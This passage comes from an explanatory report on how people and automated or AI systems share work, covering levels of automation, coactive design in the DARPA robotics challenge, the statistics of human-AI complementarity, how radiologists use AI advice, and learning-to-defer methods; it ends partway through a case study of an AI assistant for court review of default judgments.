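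The game is also scored by average, which hides the rare failures that matter most in high-stakes work. An agent that helps its partner deliver ten soups in 99 games out of 100 but none in the other averages 9.9, so it outranks one that helps deliver nine every time. The game restarts after a failure too, so an agent can learn by colliding with its partner thousands of times.

The experiments therefore give good evidence that practising with copies of itself prepares an agent poorly for working with people, and that more varied practice helps. They give much weaker evidence that an agent trained with more variety would be safe working beside a rescuer. Designers would need to add hidden information, changing goals and partners who are tired or mistaken, and to measure the worst outcomes separately from the average.

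## Sharing tasks instead of dividing them

Two *Overcooked* players who each make their own soup hardly need each other. Designers of automated systems have often aimed for a similar division of work, breaking a job into functions and assigning each one to a person or a machine. Researchers call this function allocation.

The list of human and machine strengths that Dekker and Woods mocked is the best-known guide to dividing tasks between people and machines. It comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, the list gives judgement, inductive reasoning and long-term memory as human strengths, and speed, smoothly applied force and deductive reasoning as machine strengths. Sixty years later, de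 Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found that researchers still cited its 11 statements. Some of these are now out of date, since a database can store more than anyone could remember and language models do a good deal of work that used to need human judgement.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying the remote control of underwater robots, proposed a range of options between manual and automatic control. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce the usual short version, which has ten levels. For a machine that sets a patient's drug dose, these levels would look like this.

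| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the nurse works out and sets the dose |
| 2 | Lists all the possible doses |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one dose |
| 5 | Sets that dose if the nurse approves |
| 6 | Sets it unless the nurse objects within a time limit |
| 7 | Sets it, then tells the nurse |
| 8 | Sets it, and tells the nurse only if asked |
| 9 | Sets it, and tells the nurse only if its own rules call for it |
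| 10 | Sets it without involving the nurse at all |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They applied levels of automation separately to four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, software might gather and analyse a patient's readings by itself but leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor.

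More automation should help while it works and hurt when it fails, because the person has lost track of the task. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) compares this to felling trees, since taller ones fall harder. Its main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and two others published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of a system from least to most automated and ranked the results in the same way, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

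| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

If there were no ties, a tau of +0.51 would mean that the more automated version did better in about three out of four comparisons. The method measures how consistently results point in one direction, not how large the differences are, so a loss of two seconds counts the same as a loss of control. This is a serious limitation when designing systems whose failures can kill.

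The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments where the more automated version chose actions rather than only analysing information. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The meta-analysis therefore recommends keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured how well people performed manually after a failure, and both were by members of the group that wrote the meta-analysis.

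Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) looked separately at the four experiments that used other people, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no difference in two. Only one of the four tested what happened after a failure, and it found no effect.

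*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off under realistic conditions, using expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. More automation did not make the operators worse at dealing with a fault, and it improved one measure of their awareness. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant had failed while the automation that helped the operators was still working. The experiment also lacked a measure of routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did point to the predicted problems. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect holds in complex real work. For now, the trade-off seems a reasonable warning to designers, but not a basis for calculating the right level of automation.

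David Kaber opened a debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018 by defending levels of automation while admitting that the results conflict. Jamieson and Skraaning report him as arguing that levels are "handy" and that researchers should not discard them before they have a replacement. They answer that a model that predicts poorly is not handy in safety-critical design, and that the lack of an alternative doesn't make it more accurate. Sheridan, whose scheme they were arguing about, wrote that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective", according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. He expected design to keep relying mostly on experience, art, and trial and error.

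Practitioners have had mixed experiences with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote the flight deck working group's 2013 report, which found that several airlines had begun with rigid levels and then abandoned them. An autopilot, an automatic throttle and a flight computer can run in many combinations, which do not fit a single ranking from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes. The car industry, however, has adopted its own levels.

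Kaber has since taken a more defensible position. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he recommends using levels of automation in the early concept stage, when designers are comparing broad options. For detailed design and testing, he recommends adding other methods, including coactive design, which starts from what people and machines need from each other.

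### The work that an allocation leaves out

Suppose a hospital chooses level 6 for its dosing machine and gives the nurse one minute to object. The level specifies who may act but leaves open how the nurse will notice the countdown while treating another patient, what she would need to see to judge the dose, and what the machine should do if she has left the room. Johnson and colleagues (2011) point out that Sheridan and Verplank, in describing this level, say the person must have plenty of time to stop the machine but list no function for stopping it.

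They also question whether a higher level always gives the machine more power. A machine at level 3 only offers choices, but if the nurse has no other source of information, she cannot choose a dose it has left out. A machine at level 7 acts first, but she can at least see what it did. The level also depends on where the task begins and ends. Johnson and colleagues give the example of cars that drove themselves around a competition course. The cars could have counted as fully autonomous there, but none could have gone to a shop and bought groceries. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for a single decision, but other researchers later applied it to whole jobs.

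One response is to let the division of tasks change during the work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of adaptive automation describes systems that change how much they automate in real time, for example when an operator's workload rises or performance falls. Such a system could take over routine checks during an emergency, when a fixed division might overload the operator. But each change gives the operator something new to keep track of, much as an uncommanded mode change does in a cockpit.

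### How coactive design works

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out a method for finding and supporting the ways partners depend on each other. The method starts from capacity, which is everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A robot may know the way to the refrigerator and be able to lift a can, but lack the capacity to fetch a drink because its battery is too low.

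Hard interdependence arises when one partner lacks a capacity that the task requires. Johnson and colleagues argue that most robotics work deals with this kind. They suggest that soft interdependence, where help is useful but not essential, distinguishes great teams from good ones, although they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

Meeting one need can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog now has a way to steer around obstacles, but also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Designers therefore have to re-examine the whole task after each addition.

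The method's main tool is the interdependence analysis table. A designer fills it in as follows:

1. Break the task into subtasks, and list the capacities that each one requires.
2. Choose one team member as the performer of each subtask and treat the others as possible supporters.
3. Rate the performer's capacity to do the subtask and each supporter's capacity to help, using four colours.
4. Repeat with a different performer until every realistic arrangement is in the table.
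5. Decide which arrangements to support, and work out what the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct in each.

The colours have different meanings for performers and supporters.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Must supply what the performer lacks |
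| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

In one example, a robot has to pick up a fire hose, connect it to a spigot and open the valve, with a remote operator working over a slow network link. The table below draws on Johnson and colleagues' account of picking up the hose. Some of the ratings are illustrative, including all those for connecting the hose and opening the valve.

| Subtask | Robot performs, operator supports | Operator performs, robot supports | What they need from the design |
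|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hose | Robot red: cannot recognise it | Operator green, robot orange: must supply the pictures | Observability: live video. Directability: a way to mark the hose's position for the robot |
| Walk to it | Robot yellow: may fall. Operator red | Operator red: the delay is too long to control balance | Predictability: planned footsteps on screen before the robot takes them |
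| Position the hand | Robot yellow, operator yellow | Operator yellow, robot yellow | Predictability: a preview of the arm's position. Directability: a way to adjust it |
| Check the grip | Robot red: cannot tell whether it has the hose | Operator green, robot orange: must supply the view | Observability: a view from any side. Directability: a command to try again |
| Connect the hose | Robot yellow, operator yellow | Operator yellow, robot yellow | Observability: whether the ends line up. Directability: small corrections |
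| Turn the valve | Robot yellow, operator yellow | Operator orange, robot orange: must supply the force | Observability: how far the valve has turned. Predictability: when the robot will stop. Directability: stop and reverse |

The table shows that the operator and robot would depend on each other even if recognition were given to the operator and movement to the robot, as a Fitts list might have done. The operator can find the hose only if the robot sends pictures, and the robot can use the result only if the operator has a way to mark the position. In the walking row, neither arrangement offers useful help with balance, so the designer has to make the robot's walking as reliable as possible. Either partner can position the hand, but neither is fully reliable at it, so Johnson and colleagues supported both, letting one try if the other failed.

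They met these needs with a three-dimensional model of the scene that the operator could view from any angle. The operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real one in the video, which told the robot where the hose was. A virtual arm showed where the robot's arm would end up, in green if the robot could reach that position and red if it couldn't. The virtual hose created a new need, just as the guide dog does. The robot's estimate of its own position drifted, so the virtual hose drifted too, and the operator had to drag it back into place 34 times over five runs. The virtual hose's drift was also useful, because it showed the operator how far off the robot's estimate was.

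### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson and colleagues belonged to a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) that used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the challenge as the simulated first stage of a contest for disaster robots. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated the same model of humanoid robot, with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross mud, hills and debris, connect a hose and open a valve, and drive a car. Each task had five versions, and teams had 30 minutes for each attempt. The organisers varied details such as the position of objects and the resistance of the valve without telling the teams beforehand.

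DARPA also limited how much data the teams could exchange with the robot, to encourage autonomous solutions. The IHMC team accepted a penalty for using more data so that the operator could stay involved. It won with 52 points out of 60, while the runner-up, Worcester Polytechnic Institute, scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, and IHMC's lead may have come partly from recovering better, as Johnson and colleagues believe.

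Their account of automating the grasp shows how the table changed the design. At first they recorded a successful attempt as a script, a fixed sequence of actions, and played it back. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. They then made the script pause before each step and show the operator what would come next. The operator could now see a mistake coming, but could only abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

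The team used an average of ten scripts in each of its five hose runs. Half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. In each run, the operator paused scripts about nine times to check progress and corrected them about seven times. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time by trying again, making adjustments or switching to another method.

This ability to recover mattered a great deal. Eight failures in 50 is a success rate of 84 percent per script. If any failure had ended the run, and if failures were independent, the chance of getting through ten scripts would have been

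0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17,

or about one run in six. Without the operator's corrections it would probably have been lower still.

The operator used the virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands and moved individual joints directly for the other 1 percent. Moving joints directly is slow and awkward, but Johnson and colleagues report that the team would have failed three of the five hose runs without this control. A designer who looked only at usage figures might have removed it to simplify the screen. A control that people rarely use can still be essential, especially in an open environment, where nobody can predict which situation will require it.

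In another example, from the driving task, the car ran off the road on a sharp bend and had to back away from a building. The robot had an automatic method for selecting reverse gear, but the method failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what was wrong and used other controls to engage reverse.

### What one team's account can prove

The results show that a team that built its system this way could perform very well under pressure on tasks it had not seen in detail. The intervention counts show that the operator often used the shared controls, which is better evidence than a designer's claim that people *could* step in.

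The results cannot show that coactive design caused the win. IHMC may have had better walking software, more skilled operators or more effective practice, and nobody built the same robot system without the method for comparison. The other teams also had human operators, so the competition did not compare teamwork with full autonomy. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method. The claim about the three runs is also the team's own judgement of what would otherwise have happened.

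Failures in the competition also did little harm. A simulated robot that drops a hose can pick it up again, and one that falls loses points or time. A surgical robot that cuts an artery has no comparable second attempt. For such work, the eight failures may be the relevant figure rather than the eight recoveries, and the design would need more checks before the robot acts. Johnson and colleagues' table can accommodate this, but its colours rate only how well someone can do a subtask. It would make sense to add a column for the harm a mistake could cause and whether anyone could undo it.

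### Mixed levels on uncrewed boats

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a naval study on control screens for a fleet of uncrewed surveillance boats, combines levels of automation with some of the same concerns. It applies an eight-level scheme adapted from NASA to four stages of a decision: observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.

The researchers first built one version at level 4, in which the system proposes tasks and a person selects them, and another at level 6, in which the person sets goals and the system acts on them. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that progressed from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither version was clearly better throughout. The researchers then designed a mixed version, which two more experts evaluated. In this version, the system gathers and interprets information largely by itself, but the operator can open the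 unfiltered data. The system ranks possible actions and explains its reasons, and the operator can add other actions. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically but needs human approval for dangerous or escalatory ones.

The experts preferred different levels at different stages, which supports Johnson and colleagues' objection to assigning one level to a whole system. But four experts reviewing a concept can't show that crews would perform better with it. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators may lose track of who is in control, or rely too heavily on the system's interpretation and intervene late.

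More worryingly, the approval rule in the detailed design lets the system carry out a dangerous action after the operator's approval "or the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval". An operator who is dealing with another boat could therefore authorise an escalation by doing nothing. A designer using an interdependence table would have to ask how the system can tell that the operator has seen the request. If it can't, waiting is probably the safer default for escalatory actions, though a boat that must avoid an imminent collision may not have time to wait.

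The study does more than assign levels. Its design template also lists what the operator must be able to do, such as interpret raw sensor data, and what the system must show. This makes the study closer to coactive design than its title suggests and supports Kaber's view that designers can use both methods.

### Agents that change with each release

Johnson and colleagues stress that the table must be updated as the design changes. At first, the remote operator in the hose task had no way to see the hose. After they built a basic video screen, the operator could find it, and they changed the rating. This was easy because they controlled the robot's software and knew what they had altered. A hospital that uses a language-model agent may receive a new version several times a year, with different strengths and no list of which ratings have changed.

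The size of the table is another difficulty. If each team member takes a turn as performer while all the others act as supporters, the number of ratings is

ratings = required capacities × (team members)².

Six capacities shared between one robot and one operator give 24 possible arrangements, and 40 capacities in a team of five give 1,000. Designers can leave out arrangements that make no sense, such as having the receptionist choose a drug, but they would still struggle to review a large table by hand every few months.

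They could save effort by linking each rating of the agent's abilities to a test, rerunning the tests after every update, and reconsidering only the rows where the result changed. An agent could draft the revised table, but its rating of its own reliability would need independent evidence.

People may still be needed after an agent's rating improves. If a new version of an agent finds nearly all drug interactions, its rating changes from yellow to green, and a hospital might drop the pharmacist's check. The hospital could then also lose an unlisted check on doses, as UCSF did with its pill robot. Before removing a supporter, designers should find out what else that person does during the subtask, preferably by watching the work.

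This points to a weakness the table shares with the Fitts list, since both depend on somebody listing the right functions. The problem is greater with a language-model agent, which may choose its own steps and use a different method each time. Designers probably cannot make a row for every step it might take, but they can make rows for the points where its work affects the world, such as changing a prescription or sending an ambulance, and specify what people must see and be able to change at each one. These points should stay much the same between releases, even if the agent reaches them differently.

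Johnson and colleagues' evidence comes from one operator and one robot whose abilities the team knew well. Their method seems likely to work for other defined jobs with a few critical actions, such as dispensing drugs. It is much less clear that the method can keep up with a general-purpose agent whose users give it new kinds of work every day.

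## When joint judgement beats either partner alone

A pharmacist who checks an agent's list of drug interactions protects patients only by catching interactions the agent missed. If both overlook the same ones, the second check takes time and creates false confidence. Complementarity, or doing better together than either could alone, therefore depends on how the pharmacist's and agent's errors differ as well as how many they make.

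The partners can make different errors because they have different information. A nurse can see that a patient is sweating, while software can search ten years of records in a second. The partners may also be good at different things. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people and a language model on spotting deception in conversations. People tended to catch social manipulation, and the model tended to catch technical threats. Errors can also differ by chance, since a tired person's lapses need not fall on the cases that software finds hard.

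### The chance that both miss a hazard

Suppose a person working alone catches a share *h* of hazards and a machine catches a share *a*. The chance that both miss a given hazard is

P(both miss) = (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) + *r* × √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *a*(1 − *a*)),

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if their misses are unrelated and positive if they tend to miss the same hazards.

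In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses a laboratory example to argue that an imperfect AI system can be useful as a second check. A researcher finds 80 percent of hazards and the system finds 70 percent. The probability that both miss a hazard is then 0.06 + 0.183*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation *r* | Hazards both miss, per 100 | Relationship between their errors |
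|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0 | Each catches everything the other misses |
| 0 | 6 | Unrelated |
| 0.25 | 11 | Some hazards are hard for both |
| 0.5 | 15 | Many hazards are hard for both |
| 0.76 | 20 | The machine catches nothing the person missed |

The researcher alone would miss 20 hazards in 100. A second check cuts this to 6 if its errors are unrelated to the researcher's, but only to about 15 if the errors correlate at *r* = 0.5. Radpour's figures assume the errors are independent. Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind, but expects them to be uncommon when the machine only advises. That seems optimistic, because a blurred image or an ambiguous record can mislead both partners.

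The formula also assumes that it is enough for one partner to catch a hazard. This is true if either partner can stop the work, but the pair then raises more false alarms than either would alone. If the person wrongly flags 5 percent of safe situations and the machine 10 percent, independently, the pair will flag 14.5 percent. If the person has the final say, a machine's warning helps only when the person accepts it. In the independent case, the machine catches 14 of the 20 hazards the person missed. If the person dismisses half of those warnings, 13 hazards in 100 go undetected instead of 6.

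Sometimes a positive result from one partner should not be enough to act on. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. After one positive result, the patient has only a 6.5 percent chance of having the disease. After two independent positives, the chance is 83 percent, which might justify a risky treatment. But requiring both would find only 49 percent of the people who are ill.

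The other assumption is that seeing the machine's judgement does not change the person's own. Suppose the system finds 70 percent of hazards, and the researcher looks less carefully when it raises no alarm, catching 40 percent of the hazards it missed instead of 80 percent. Even if the researcher accepts every warning, the pair misses 18 hazards in 100, only two fewer than the researcher would miss alone.

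### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), and a negative value means the pair did worse than the comparison.

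| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against the better partner alone | −0.23 |
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better partner, where the person was stronger | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better partner, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |
| Pair against the better partner, on decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| Pair against the better partner, on creating something | +0.19 |

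On average, then, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better partner alone. A hospital that compared its doctors before and after buying a diagnostic system could see a clear improvement without learning that the system alone would have done better. The result for creative tasks is weak, since it rests on 34 effects and could be due to chance.

In two tasks from the same set of experiments, the pair beat both partners only when the person was more accurate than the AI. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 percent of the time alone, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. When they classified birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone, the AI again 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. If the errors were independent and somebody always knew which partner to believe, the pairs could have reached about 88 percent on reviews and 95 percent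 on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

The average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular system, because results varied greatly between experiments. Picking whichever partner scored higher in an experiment also slightly favours that partner, because luck affects the scores. The analysis left out work that neither partner can do alone, such as the fire-hose task in the robotics challenge.

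Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) raise a more specific objection in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, which re-examines all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study gave people one session, about 30 cases and no information about whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten studies gave participants the correct answers. Results in those studies were somewhat better, with an average *g* of +0.12 compared with −0.17 in the studies without feedback, although neither figure clearly differs from zero.

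The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31), while explanations with feedback were associated with an uncertain gain (+0.30). No study had deliberately varied feedback, so other features of these experiments may account for the difference. Feedback is also hard to provide in much dangerous work. A radiologist may not learn for months, if ever, whether a shadow was cancer.

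Later reviews of health care are consistent with the main finding. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. Such studies are difficult to compare because researchers define effectiveness inconsistently, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues) found in a review of 140 of them.

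Xu and colleagues looked for complementarity across a wider range of tasks, including answering factual questions, working with long documents and detecting deception. They collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small model released in 2025. On the test questions, the majority answer among people was right 49.9 percent of the time, and the model's answer was right 68.9 percent of the time. The best rule for choosing between the two answers, based on how confident each side was, reached 69.3 percent.

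People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers could therefore have reached about 78 percent, so the rule used in the study captured very little of the possible gain. Both were wrong on about 22 percent, compared with the 16 percent that independent errors would produce. By the formula above, the correlation between their errors was roughly 0.3. The participants were not experts, and the study was too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably. The overlap could be different with specialists or a stronger model.

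### How radiologists used the machine's advice

A good second opinion can add little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists were more accurate when they had the history, but the AI predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

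Alex Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI's predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 20 percent chance of pneumonia before the scan, and a shadow on the image triples the odds. The radiologist should estimate 43 percent. If the AI reports the same shadow and the radiologist counts it again, the estimate rises to 69 percent without any new evidence.

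Amin and colleagues describe the general case with a simple relationship:

gain from the machine's advice = value of its new information − loss from using the advice badly.

The second term can be larger. For example, a technician might average ten equally reliable readings from a furnace while a machine averages five, four of which the technician already has. If each reading has an error variance of 1, the technician's average alone has a variance of 0.100. Adding the one new reading properly would lower it to 0.091. But if the technician treats the machine's average as five new readings, the four shared ones count twice and the variance rises to 0.102, slightly worse than if the technician had ignored the machine.

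A radiologist can double count some AI predictions and trust others too little. They may give too much weight to a vague prediction that repeats what the image shows, and too little to a clear one that would correct a mistake. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, would therefore fix only one of these errors.

In joint judgement, the AI's rare large errors matter most. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference answer, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points. When the prediction was off by more than 80 points, seeing it increased their error by an average of 16.8 points. Predictions this inaccurate were very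 uncommon, but each increased error by about 25 times as much as an accurate one reduced it.

Years of practice, a specialism in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more either. Yu and colleagues show that a careless analysis would suggest they did, because a radiologist who gets an unlucky set of cases when working without AI will usually do better on the next measurement, even without AI's help. The study gives little support for giving AI only to junior staff. A hospital would do better to measure how each radiologist performs with the system.

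Knowing how far the partners' errors overlap is important for any method of combining their judgements. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a limit for yes-or-no questions where the only inputs are well-calibrated probabilities, meaning events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Any fixed rule that does not essentially always follow the same partner will sometimes do worse than the weaker one. Knowing more about how the partners differ can provide a way around this limit. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement if the two partners' errors are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

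### Changing how people receive advice

A designer can ask people to judge a case before they see the machine's answer. This keeps their first judgement independent, since people cannot easily ignore an answer once they have seen it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Correct AI predictions made participants more accurate even when the experimenters had told them to ignore the AI.

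In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before accepting advice, including asking for their own answer first. These methods reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation, but people liked them less. They also take time that staff on a busy ward may not have. In the health-care meta-analysis that Qian summarises, reviewing the AI's output and the clinician's own assessment together worked better than handing off from one to the other in sequence. Asking for a first opinion is compatible with this finding, since a clinician can record one and still compare the two answers side by side.

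Software can also combine judgements that people and AI systems make separately. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements statistically has well-documented gains. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of several people and several AI systems made the most reliable diagnoses, because the people and the machines made different errors. However, the cases were written descriptions, and few patients can wait for a whole panel to assess them.

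Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither the AI's explanations nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference on average. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and co-authors published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can be persuasive without giving the reader any way to check it. A reference to the exact line of a medical record is more useful, because a doctor can check whether that line supports the recommendation.

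Confidence figures help only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. On the deception tasks in Xu and colleagues' study, the model's confidence did this no better than chance. People can also disregard good figures. Moehring told Krass that people checking facts in another experiment sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true, mainly because they overestimated their own information.

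Kokje and colleagues tested the effect of giving people a single accuracy figure for a whole system. They told 94 participants that face-matching software was 95 percent accurate, 70 percent accurate or of unknown accuracy. The software was the same each time and was right in about 93 percent of cases. The 70 percent label made people less accurate when the software was right, but they were misled less when it was wrong. A single figure can make people more or less cautious, but they can't use it to identify the cases that need caution.

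When the model was unsure of a question, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. But nearly all the clear improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly. Where it was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points could have been due to chance. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

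Splitting the work gave uneven results. The model broke each question into smaller ones, answered those on which its confidence was high and passed the rest to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but lowered it by 42 points on a set of hard science questions. It did not help with detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, for example, the model might produce subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the speaker was hiding something. Dividing a judgement can remove the question that needed a person, just as the pill robot removed the pharmacist's unlisted check. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to show whether doing so usually works.

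### Learning to defer

A machine can also pass whole cases to a person. The simplest way is to pass on any case where the machine's confidence falls below a threshold, but this ignores whether the person is likely to do any better. Learning to defer, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits to Madras and colleagues, takes the person's abilities into account. It works as follows:

1. Developers collect past cases with a known correct answer and the answer that a person gave without help.
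2. They train one part of the system, the classifier, to answer cases, and another, the rejector, to decide who should answer.
3. They score the two parts together. In each case, only the error of whoever answered counts:

   error = (1 − *d*) × *M* + *d* × *P*

Here *d* is 1 if the machine defers and 0 if it answers. *M* is 1 if the machine's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and *P* is defined the same way for the person's answer. Training cannot easily minimise a count of errors directly, because a small adjustment usually leaves the count unchanged. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. On a new case, the ideal system defers if the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer is.

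If the machine is 60 percent sure of its reading of an X-ray and radiologists are right on similar images 75 percent of the time, it should defer to them. If radiologists are right on only 50 percent of similar images, the machine should answer, even though under a confidence threshold the case might have gone to a radiologist. In dangerous work both answers may be too unreliable, and a hospital could order another test.

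An invented example of 1,000 scans shows the possible gain. On 800 ordinary scans, the machine is right 95 percent of the time and the radiologist 85 percent. On 200 unusual ones, the machine is right 60 percent of the time and the radiologist 80 percent. The machine alone gets 880 right and the radiologist alone 840. If the machine handles the ordinary scans and leaves the unusual ones to the radiologist, together they get 920 right. The radiologist doesn't have to combine two opinions, so there is no double counting.

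Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar recommendation from their experiment. They argue that unless radiologists can overcome their mistakes in using AI, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also argue for separate roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

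The method has weaknesses that matter where errors are grave. The machine may be confidently wrong and keep a case that a person would have recognised at once. The rejector also depends on old records of how people performed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) treats that performance as changing over time. A radiologist who now sees only unusual scans may get better at them, or may tire and forget what an ordinary scan looks like. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists further risks, including uneven error rates between groups of patients and unclear responsibility for the result.

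A hospital could address the first two problems by sending staff a random sample of the cases that the machine would otherwise handle alone. If there were 8,000 such cases a month, a 2 percent sample would give staff 160 to check. That would keep them in practice and reveal common errors, but it would probably miss a fault that affects one case in 5,000.

### A case where assistance worked

In the United States, a court can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County has to review as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, with about four minutes for each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. In 4 percent, a serious defect should have prevented the judgment,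 and in 10 percent, the court should have reduced the amount.

They then built an assistant to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had filed within the time limit. For each requirement, the software searches the case file for relevant pages, and a language model extracts quotations and tables from them. The software discards any extract it cannot find in the original file. The model then writes a recommendation from the remaining extracts, with links that let the reviewer see each passage on its original page.

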